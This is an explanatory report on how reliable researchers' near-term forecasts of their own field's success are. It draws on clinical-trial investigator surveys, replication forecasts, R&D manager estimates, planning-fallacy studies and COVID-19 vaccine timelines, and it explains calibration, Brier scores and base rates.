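# How much weight to give researchers' near-term forecasts that their own field will succeed

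## What a success forecast says and how its accuracy is measured

A success forecast is a statement by someone working in a field that the field will reach a stated goal by a stated time. Researchers make such forecasts in grant applications, interviews and conference talks, and funders, officials and patients plan around them. For example, the head of a laboratory that develops blood tests for cancer might say of a test for early-stage pancreatic cancer, "Within two years we will have a reliable test." The laboratory head is an insider, meaning someone who works in the field the forecast is about. Most people who hear the forecast are outsiders and cannot check the laboratory's work.

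Psychologists and sociologists of science both study statements like this one. The psychologists compare people's stated probabilities with what happened afterwards. The sociologists are more interested in what people achieve by talking about the future, whether or not their predictions come true.

### Goals, probabilities, bets and appeals

The sentence about the test may state a goal. A laboratory head who says it to the team may mean only that they are all working towards a test within two years. If the two years pass without one, the laboratory has missed its goal, but the head said nothing false.

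A forecast may instead express a probability, say 80%. One failure does not refute that forecast, since it implies a one-in-five chance of failure. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. But a researcher who says 80% on fifty occasions and then sees only twenty successes was plainly too confident.

A bet is easier to settle, because its terms fix in advance what counts as losing. It also gives some indication of the speaker's probability, since someone who risks £200 to win £100 on the test should think its chance of success is at least two in three. Bets can also be made without money. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) proposed "reputational bets" between scientific camps, which would agree before seeing the data how far each should change its mind if the results went against it.

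Forecasts often carry a condition, such as "two years, if the grant comes through." If the grant does not come through, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and to declare that "all bets are off" when conditions change. An outsider needs the overall probability of success, including cases where the conditions are not met. If success has an 80% chance with the grant and no chance without it, and the grant has a 50% chance of coming through, the overall probability is 40%.

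Finally, the sentence may be an appeal for support. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied how people in biomedicine use talk of the future to raise money and coordinate work. The Making Science Public blog post *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) describes the same mechanism, in which portraying a future prompts investments that help bring it about. In Borup and Konrad's account, *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (2004), a promise starts out vague, others turn it into requirements for specific functions, and those requirements justify a funded project, which produces new promises. Several rounds may narrow the gap between the promise and the work. An appeal succeeds when support arrives, even if the test never takes place, so its success is not evidence that the forecast was accurate.

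### Target, date, probability and test of success

A forecast that anyone can score has a target, a date, a probability and a test of success. The invented sentence has a date and a partly specified target, but no probability. It also has no test of success, so nobody could say in two years' time whether a given blood test was "reliable".

Forecasts often use terms that could describe several different events. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of whether the robotaxi firm Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. Similarly, "reliable test" could mean a paper with good results on stored blood, a regulator's approval, or routine use in hospitals, and these may be years apart.

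Vagueness also protects the forecaster. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, and a forecaster whose prediction looks wrong can always reply that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. The usual remedy is the clairvoyance test, which requires that a person who could see the future should be able to settle the question without asking what it meant. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described questions that pass this test as resolvable within a set time and with complete clarity.

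A version of the sentence that passes might read: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2028 the test will both miss cancer in no more than 10% of blood samples from patients with early cancer and give false alarms in no more than 5% of healthy samples. These rates are for 1,000 samples that are new to the laboratory, half from each group."

This version is about a technical target, a result that the researchers can produce themselves. Patients care about the practical payoff, the real-world benefit that the target is meant to make possible, which here is fewer deaths from pancreatic cancer. The payoff also requires a regulator to approve the test, doctors to order it, and surgeons to have a treatment that works on the tumours it finds, none of which the laboratory controls. A listener who hears "reliable test" and thinks of lives saved has mistaken a forecast of the target for a forecast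 of the payoff.

The history of pig-organ transplants, which Brown and Michael reconstructed from documents and interviews, shows that solving a known problem may not bring a field as close to success as its researchers expect. In the early 1990s, new methods for altering animal genes promised a way to prevent hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ. A leading British company forecast clinical trials for 1996. A government regulator later recalled the general belief that after this one obstacle "it would all be plain sailing". A researcher in the industry told the interviewers that people had expected the organs to behave like human transplants once hyperacute rejection was dealt with, but that other immune barriers then appeared. By 2003, the people who had shared the early hopes considered them naive. Hindsight can distort interviews about past beliefs,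 but the company's forecast of trials in 1996 does not depend on anyone's memory.

Engineers have a partial remedy for this confusion, the technology readiness levels that NASA developed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described them at the class with Tetlock. The levels run from demonstration in a laboratory, through demonstration in the field, to use on an actual mission, so a success forecast that specifies a level is much harder to misread.

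Payoffs are also harder to score, because the questions people care about tend to be vague and the ones they can settle cleanly tend to be small. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* adds that a rigorous answer to the most important questions may take decades, and may then come too late to act on. Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. For the blood test, these might cover approval, the number of hospitals that use it, and the share of patients whose doctors find the tumour early.

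"Near-term" here means about one to ten years, which is long by the standards of forecasting research. In the tournament that Tetlock's team won, the top 2% of participants, called "superforecasters", did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead. Both groups were less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and 400 days is near the short end of the range considered here.

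### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Good probability forecasts have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

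Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two hypothetical rain forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

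Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2.

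Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believed. If a researcher believes the blood test has a 70% chance of success and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the researcher says 100% instead, the expected score rises to 0.30, which is worse.

Now suppose the same researcher has made forecasts about five tests. The last column shows the scores for someone who said 40%, the share that succeeded, each time.

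| Test | Researcher's forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap for a constant 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| C | 70% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| D | 70% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| E | 70% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average | 78% | 0.40 | 0.298 | 0.24 |

The researcher expected 78% of the tests to succeed, but 40% did, so the forecasts were badly calibrated. Their score of 0.298 is worse than the score from forecasting 40% for every test, or even 50%. Yet both successes had higher forecasts than any of the failures. An outsider who knew to read this researcher's 90% as "likely" and 70% as "probably not" would have predicted the results very well.

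*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way to separate calibration from discrimination in the Brier score. The score equals a calibration error term, minus a discrimination term that measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups with different success rates, plus a term that depends only on how common success is. The researcher's score is 0.298 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298. The discrimination term is as large as it can be and cancels the last term, so the whole score is calibration error. The constant 40% forecast scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, with no calibration error and no discrimination.

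The researcher does less well under a different breakdown, from *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), in which discrimination depends on the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not. Here the gap is only 20 points (90% against 70%). The researcher ranks the tests perfectly, but the forecasts are so close together that someone who heard only one of the five would have trouble telling whether that test would succeed.

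Real forecasts can show the same pattern. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so those forecasts were far too high. But it followed just 7% of the forecasts below 20%. Brier noted that the numbers needed adjusting, but they still carried a good deal of information about when it would rain.

Five forecasts are too few to judge a real person's accuracy. Even with a hundred forecasts at 70%, chance alone typically shifts the observed success rate by nearly five points in either direction, so it takes at least that many to distinguish a 70% forecaster from a 60% one with any confidence. Few researchers predict a hundred breakthroughs in a career, so any evidence on their accuracy has to pool forecasts from many people. This is easiest where studies are numerous and similar, as with clinical investigators who predict the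 results of their own trials.

### The base rate and the weight of a forecast

The constant 40% in the table is a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded in a similar amount of time. The past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. In practice, nobody knows the current batch's success rate in advance, so the outsider has to estimate it from earlier cases.

Which cases to count is a matter of judgement. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting a novel's sales, who could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class supplies the most data, but its books may have little in common with the new one. The narrowest class is the most natural comparison, though it may contain too few books to show the full range of outcomes. For the blood test, the candidates include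 all new diagnostic tests, blood tests for cancer, and earlier projects of the same laboratory, and each could give a different base rate. Some goals have almost no comparable cases, and Kahneman and Tversky's example was predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found.

The weight of a success forecast is how far an insider's forecast should move an outsider from the base rate, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full, once average optimism is removed). Suppose that 30% of comparable projects succeed, that their leaders forecast 70% on average, and that this project's leader forecasts 90%, which is 20 points above the usual forecast. The outsider's estimate stays at 30% with a weight of 0, rises to 40% with a weight of 0.5, and rises to 50% with a weight of 1. A publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example makes the same kind of correction. The manuscript suggests sales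 of 12,000, the average for the category is 4,000, and a weight of 0.6 gives an estimate of 8,800.

There is a case for giving insiders' forecasts a high weight. Insiders know which experiments worked last month and which problems remain, and Kahneman and Tversky themselves held that the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain much useful information. Closeness to the work can also make people more cautious. Brown and Michael draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which the people who produce knowledge are less sure of it than those who only use it. In their interviews, a biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would meet the same obstacles as pig organs, while a kidney surgeon expected fewer.

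But Brown and Michael add that the same scientists sound certain when they are looking for investment, and that an outsider often cannot tell which role the speaker is in. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people who run a project can also overlook the base rate because they know the project in such detail. Agreement among insiders helps less than it seems to. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue that the more scientists share data, methods and collaborators, the less their joint work adds to the value of their collective certainty. If ten laboratories with shared data and methods all forecast success in two years, they may be repeating one judgement.

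Experts in general have a mixed record as forecasters. An early study by Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly on political and economic events. It found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. They were anonymous and had no prize to win, so the study probably did not show how well they could forecast at their best. Forecasters in a later forecasting tournament did much better, but according to Tetlock's colleague Barbara Mellers, their ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with their accuracy.

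## How well researchers predict the results of their own studies

Clinical trials are some of the best evidence on how accurately researchers forecast their own work. Investigators start thousands of trials a year and register many of them publicly beforehand, with a target number of patients and an expected completion date. Each trial also has a primary outcome, the measurement that mainly decides whether the treatment worked. Outsiders can therefore check later whether a trial went as its leader expected.

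### Principal investigators and their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, used these records to test principal investigators, the researchers who lead trials. Every month from September 2013 to April 2017, the team searched the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov for new trials that had not yet started recruiting patients. They emailed the leaders of 4,443 trials, and 740 (16.7%) replied. Each investigator made forecasts for one trial, within about six and a half months of registering it.

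The investigators estimated the probability that their trial would have a positive primary result (a benefit too large to be easily explained by chance), that it would recruit its full target number of patients, and that it would finish by the date in the registry. By June 2019, the team could check the primary results of 104 trials, recruitment in 281 and completion dates in 536.

| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
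|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guesswork gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researcher who forecast the five blood tests would have an AUC of 1 despite a poor Brier score.

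The investigators were too optimistic about primary results, recruitment and completion dates. Their forecasts scored no better than always saying 50% for primary results, and much worse than that for the other two.

When forecasting primary results, the investigators could still tell promising trials from unpromising ones, but poor calibration worsened their Brier score about as much as this ability improved it. The team reported a calibration error of 0.064, and the last term in the earlier breakdown of the score, which depends only on the success rate, is 0.246. A total of 0.25 therefore implies a discrimination term of about 0.06. With the same discrimination and no calibration error, the investigators would have scored about 0.19. For completion dates, the calibration error was 0.406 and the last term is 0.116, which already add up to 0.52 and leave almost nothing for discrimination.

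These figures are rough because 104 trials is a small sample, and the AUC for primary results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. It's also unclear how much private knowledge helped the investigators tell which trials would succeed, because the study compared them only with forecasts that gave every trial the same probability. Some kinds of trial succeed more often than others, and an outsider can look up a trial's kind in the registry.

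### The base rate for finishing on time

One of those constant forecasts was the base rate. The team calculated from registry records that 54.0% of trials recruited their full target and 27.3% finished on time, using more than 7,000 trials for each figure. Someone who gave these two numbers for every trial would have scored 0.26 on recruitment and 0.14 on completion dates, while the investigators scored 0.38 and 0.52.

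Even the 27.3% is probably too high, because it covers only trials that had an actual completion date in the registry by December 2019. Trials still running past their planned date were late, but they were left out because they had no completion date yet. If 15 of 100 trials finish on time, 40 finish late and 45 are overdue and still running, counting only the finished trials gives an on-time rate of 15 out of 55, or 27%, when the true rate is 15%. Benjamin and colleagues counted overdue trials as late in their own sample, which may explain much of the gap between 27.3% and 13.4%. Any base rate taken only from finished projects has the same bias.

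The test was strict. A trial that recruited 98 of its 100 planned patients counted as missing its recruitment target, and one that closed a week late counted as missing its deadline, so the 13.4% does not show how long the delays were. But the survey asked about the exact registered date, so investigators who expected a small delay could have given a low probability.

### Who replied, and whether they meant it

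One in six investigators replied, and they may have been unusual. The team compared them with a random sample of 100 non-responders. The two groups had similar publication records, and their trials were broadly alike in the samples used to assess forecasts of recruitment and dates. But the 104 trials with primary results were more often large, late-stage and randomised than the non-responders' trials, and only 12% of them concerned cancer, compared with 43% of the non-responders'.

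Investigators may also publish good news sooner than bad. If so, 43.3% overstates how often these trials succeed, and the investigators were even more overoptimistic than they appear. Trials that report early may have run more smoothly, too. Among the 104 trials for which the team knew all three outcomes, the forecasts of recruitment and completion were somewhat more accurate.

The investigators may also not have believed their own answers. They received no reward for accuracy, nearly all answered in multiples of five, and some may have felt that a trial's leader should sound confident. If so, they were less optimistic than their answers suggest. The survey may still be a good guide to the forecasts outsiders hear, which are subject to the same pressure to sound confident.

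Trial protocols record researchers' forecasts without a survey, because investigators have to state how large a benefit they expect in order to calculate how many patients they need. In *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues compared these expectations with the results of large US cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017. They used the hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or other bad events under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one. The observed ratio was typically 1.26 times the expected one. For instance, a team that expected to cut the death rate by 30% would have seen a cut of about 12%. More than three-quarters of the protocols gave no reason for the size of the expected benefit.

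Benjamin and colleagues point out another explanation for such numbers. A trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit, and investigators who know they cannot recruit that many may write down a larger benefit than they expect, so that a smaller trial looks adequate. This is a good reason to ask researchers for probabilities directly, as the survey did.

### Forecasts of other people's trials

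If investigators are too optimistic because the trials are their own, experts with no stake in a trial should be less so. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast the primary results of five trials each in their own subspecialty (*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, 2021). On average, the specialists put the chance of success at 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded. The published study is weak evidence for the claim in Clinical Research News' *Experts Struggle To Predict Trial Outcomes* (2018) that experts tend to be too pessimistic about trials, because the gap was only six points and there were so few trials that one or two different results would have closed it.

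The oncologists were right about the overall success rate but could not tell which trials would succeed. Their forecasts had an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance, and a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but did not help identify the successful trials.

Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. They recruited 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. A randomly chosen half first predicted the results of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Everyone then forecast the results of trials that were still running. The training made no detectable difference (Brier scores were 0.21 with it and 0.22 without it), but both groups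 did better than they would have by always forecasting 50%. Their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70, and their calibration error was only 0.01.

The two studies are hard to reconcile, and there is less evidence than the large number of forecasts suggests. Doussau and colleagues collected 1,217 forecasts, but these covered only 25 trials. When dozens of specialists share an opinion about a trial, most of them turn out right or wrong together. The difference between an AUC of 0.52 and one of 0.70 may therefore come from which trials each team happened to choose.

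At face value, the later study suggests that leading a trial increases researchers' optimism more than their knowledge. The principal investigators ranked trials about as well as Doussau's specialists, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.70 to 0.73, but their calibration error was about six times as large. The comparison is loose because the investigators worked mostly outside cancer and each judged a different trial.

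A fairer test compares forecasts of the same trial from people inside and outside the project. Benjamin and colleagues cite one such study of three neurology trials, in which co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Co-investigators have less at stake than principal investigators, and three trials are too few to settle the question. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute all of the principal investigators' optimism to their personal stake.

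Doctors can be well calibrated when they forecast familiar kinds of cases. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated how long 102 new patients with incurable cancer would live. The estimates for individuals were imprecise, but half the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist's middle estimate, as expected if the estimates were well calibrated. The oncologists had seen many such patients die, and they were asked how long "similar patients" would survive, which directed them to a reference class. Principal investigators see few trials through to the end, and those in the survey were asked only about the trial at hand.

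### Whether cancer experiments would replicate

Researchers can also be too optimistic about experiments they did not carry out. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to independently repeat prominent laboratory experiments, following protocols published in advance. Before the results came out, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 experts and 58 students and junior researchers to forecast the results of six of the repeats, all with mice (*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 2017). Only about 6% of the experts they invited took part.

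On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large as in the original. Five of the six results were available when the team analysed the forecasts, and none met either standard. If each repeat had an independent 75% chance of finding a significant effect, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. The experts' Brier score for these forecasts was 0.55, similar to the principal investigators' score on completion dates.

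How badly the experiments failed is open to dispute. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, described the first results as mixed, and critics considered two of the repeats impossible to interpret. In two cases, the new and original data combined still showed evidence of an effect. The forecasters may have been right about the biology and wrong about whether another laboratory could demonstrate it with a fixed protocol. That would still be a forecasting error, because they were forecasting the laboratory result. Insiders can easily make this error, since someone convinced that an idea is sound may pay too little attention to whether the next experiment will work.

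Experts' forecasts were no more accurate on their own topics than on others. The team had found experts by searching for people who cited each original experiment or published similar work, so it could compare forecasts on an expert's own topic with forecasts on other topics. Experts gave a probability of 75% or more in 63% of cases on their own topics, against 51% on other topics. Their Brier score for statistical significance was worse on their own topics, at 0.61 against 0.52, although chance could account for that difference. More confident experts did worse, and experts with the most influential publication records did somewhat better.

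Every repeat failed, so the most pessimistic forecasters automatically got the best scores. The study shows that people were more hopeful about their own topics, but without any successful repeats it cannot show whether they would have been better at telling good experiments from bad ones. KCUR's *Scientists Are Not So Hot At Predicting Which Cancer Studies Will Succeed* reports that one of the best forecasters was Taylor Sells, a second-year graduate student who had never done this kind of rodent experiment. Sells knew from laboratory work how hard it is to get the same result twice and was suspicious of all the published findings. In effect, Sells started from a low base rate and had no special knowledge that would have changed the forecast.

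### Research managers' estimates of technical success

Companies have long asked their research managers for probabilities to help them choose between projects. Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, examined 144 completed projects from five commercial laboratories. In two of the laboratories, staff had made two estimates for each project before the company decided whether to fund it: the probability that it would produce the intended product (technical success), and the probability that the product would sell if it did (commercial success).

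In the chemical laboratory that Meadows and Marquis analysed most closely, neither probability usefully separated the successes from the failures. In the other laboratory, an equipment manufacturer's, the economists Mansfield and Brandenburg found that projects with higher estimates succeeded more often, but that the relationship was too weak for accurate prediction.

Such studies may underrate managers because companies rarely fund projects that their own staff call hopeless, so the worst ideas never enter the data. If managers are good at rejecting ideas with a 10% chance of success but poor at distinguishing 60% from 80%, a study of funded projects will show only the weakness.

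Some companies reported much better results. *Decision-Making in Technologically Based Organizations* (Clarke, 1974), a review for the Canadian government, describes a study by William Souder at the chemical company Monsanto. The managers there understood subjective probability, and their estimates correlated very well with whether projects succeeded. *Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, 1978) reported that subjective probabilities at the Swiss company Sandoz gave reliable estimates of potential success five to ten years ahead, which covers most of what this report counts as near-term.

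Familiarity with probabilities may be part of the explanation, although Doussau's brief training did not help cancer specialists. Clarke suggests that managers' forecasts may also be self-fulfilling. A team may work harder on a project that its managers expect to succeed, and managers may neglect one they expect to fail. The forecasts would then match the outcomes even if the managers had no skill at prediction. An outsider could still use such a forecast, as long as the person making it has the power to act on it.

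Rubenstein and Schröder (1977), in *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, found that people may give different probabilities of technical success partly because of their relation to the project and their rank in the organisation. So a laboratory's official estimate may depend partly on whom the company asked.

### Specialists inside their own specialty

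Tetlock's early study of political and economic forecasts, mentioned above, can help separate the effect of knowing a subject from the effect of having a project in it. The experts answered questions inside and outside their specialty, and few had any control over the events. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book on the study, reports that specialists did about as well as well-informed professionals from other fields. Both groups did better than undergraduates. Some knowledge therefore improved forecasts, but further specialisation soon stopped helping.

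Experts in general overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than the others. This matters for success forecasts because they nearly always predict a change. Specialists whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made especially poor long-range forecasts. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, did better. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs revised their beliefs by only 19% as much as the rules of probability required, and foxes by 59%. A researcher who has built a career on one approach may resemble a hedgehog, though Tetlock did not study laboratory scientists.

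In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins suspects that many of the experts answered without much thought, with nothing at stake. But this does not explain why specialists had so little advantage, since they should have had relevant knowledge ready. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock still credited political experts with asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. An outsider might therefore learn more by asking insiders what could go wrong than by asking for a single probability.

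### Scientific results and completion dates

Principal investigators were less confident that their trials would find a positive result than that they would recruit fully or finish on time. Only 22% gave a probability of 90% or more for a positive result, while 56% did so for full recruitment and 34% for finishing on time. Another 15% gave a positive result a probability of 10% or less, compared with about 6% for full recruitment or finishing on time.

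Customs in medical research encourage doubt about results. A randomised trial is ethical only if the medical community is uncertain which treatment is better, and some investigators may have answered 50% for that reason. Investigators also have to consider the chance of failure when they calculate the size of a trial. They commonly choose a size that gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they assume, so even investigators whose assumptions are exactly right should seldom forecast more than 80%. They have no similar requirement to state the chance of missing a deadline.

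It may also be easier to tell in advance which trials will get good results than which will finish on time, because earlier studies provide some evidence about whether a particular drug works. Delays often come from slow approvals, staff changes or a shortage of willing patients, which can affect almost any trial and may not be apparent from its plan. This would explain why the investigators' AUC for completion dates was so close to chance. Investigators who were confident of finishing on time were hardly more likely to do so than those who had doubts. That is a worse problem than the ordinary planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go faster than similar projects have gone. These data justify giving some weight to investigators' views on which trials will work, and almost none to their views on when they will finish.

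Most forecasts of success predict both that something will work and that it will do so by a certain date. As a rough illustration, if a trial's result were independent of whether it finished on time, the investigators' average forecasts would imply that 43% of trials have a positive result and finish on time. The actual rates would imply about 6%.

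## Why project plans are too short

The investigators' completion dates were their worst forecasts, and the usual explanation for such errors is the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky, who named it, noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often run late before. People often do this even when underestimating harms them, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole cause.

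To estimate a date, the head of the blood-test laboratory might list the steps: collect samples, find a marker for the cancer, build the test, and try it on new patients. Each step normally takes about six months, so the total is two years. The list omits obstacles such as a broken freezer or a technician who leaves, because they are not steps in the plan. Each is unlikely, but there are so many possible obstacles that at least one will probably occur. The head also doesn't check how long the laboratory's earlier tests took. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because people adjust too little from their first figure.

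### Students' predictions for themselves and for others

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this account in five studies of university students. In the first, 37 students who were close to finishing their honours theses predicted when they would submit them. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished by that date.

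But students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The clinical investigators' dates were much less informative, perhaps because the students had only weeks of work left and could foresee most of it.

The second study covered ordinary tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. Students were 74% certain, on average, of finishing their academic tasks by the time they predicted, but finished only 37% of them by then. They were equally optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy, so they were probably not just trying to make a good impression. Paying people for accurate predictions may work better than checking them. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that such payments reduce the bias, while paying people to finish quickly makes it worse.

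In the third study, students thought aloud as they made their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about their own past projects. Most could remember being late before, but they tended to blame temporary circumstances specific to the late project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness.

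Buehler and colleagues then gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group also described how the new assignment might follow the same pattern. In the last study, other students (the observers) predicted when members of the first group would finish.

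| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who recalled and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Remembering the past made little difference unless students had to connect it to the task at hand. Even then, their predictions became less biased on average but no more accurate, because some students were now too pessimistic, which balanced those who were still too optimistic.

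The observers were far more likely than the students doing the work to mention the past (48% against 2%), and about four times as likely to mention possible obstacles. But their forecasts were too pessimistic, and at least as inaccurate as the students'. Distance from a project therefore removes the optimism but does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

These were student tasks, much smaller than a research programme, but the bias is not limited to students. *Backward planning* describes later studies that found it across personal, academic and work tasks, and Kahneman and Tversky cite similar underestimates by engineers who repaired power stations.

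### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) describes two ways to forecast a project. The inside view is based on the project's plan and details, while the outside view starts from what happened to similar projects.

Their best-known example is one of Kahneman's own projects. In 1976, he was leading a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, which reprints the 1993 account, reports estimates of 18 to 30 months.

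Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had given up, and that the rest had taken seven to ten more years to finish. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. By then, Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

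Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke", and they came from one person's memory of a few teams. The estimate Fox had given just before is more instructive, because it was as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until Kahneman asked about other teams. An outsider can likewise ask any insider what happened to the last several groups that tried something similar.

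The team members at least wrote down their estimates privately. In research by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, described in The Psychologist, people became more optimistic about completion times when they discussed them in a group. A date that a laboratory agrees on in a meeting may therefore be less accurate than the average of its members' private guesses.

### Steps in a chain and routes in parallel

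A plan can fail even if every step will probably succeed. If a goal requires four independent steps, and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Kahneman and Tversky note that people do not allow for this enough when they judge by intuition.

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose that each of the laboratory's four steps takes six months with a probability of 80% and eighteen months otherwise. A plan based on the most likely duration of each step would take two years, but the chance of finishing in that time is only 41%. The average total is 4 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 18) = 33.6 months, nearly ten months longer than the plan, because no step in this example can finish early to make up for a delay.

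The steps in a real project are seldom independent. A good team or a correct theory may help with all four. For example, if half of all projects have a 95% chance at each step and the other half have a 65% chance, the average is still 80% per step, but all four steps succeed in about 50% of projects. If a single cause decides every step, the chance that all four succeed is 80%. But when steps compete for the same money or staff, success at one may make another less likely, and the chance that all four succeed can fall as low as 20%.

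An outsider should therefore ask what an insider means by 80%. If the insider means that each of the four steps has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 41% chance of success, whether or not the steps are independent.

Trying parallel routes to the same goal improves the odds. If three laboratories try independent routes, each with a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.59³ = 79%. Positive correlation between the routes lowers this chance. If all three depend on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance remains 41%. If they share only their last step, such as approval by the same regulator, it is 71%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 80%, the chance of passing that step.

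So a forecast that a field will succeed can be reasonable even when the same forecast would be too optimistic for any one laboratory in it. How reasonable it is depends partly on whether the laboratories are really trying different things.

### Forecasts of COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020, experts made the opposite error and expected COVID-19 vaccines to arrive later than they did. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 specialists, who had worked with vaccines for a median of 25 years. In late June and early July 2020, they gave their best guess and their earliest and latest plausible dates for three milestones. *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) reported the typical answers.

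| Milestone in the US or Canada | Best guess | Earliest plausible date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | March 2021 | December 2020 | November 2020 |
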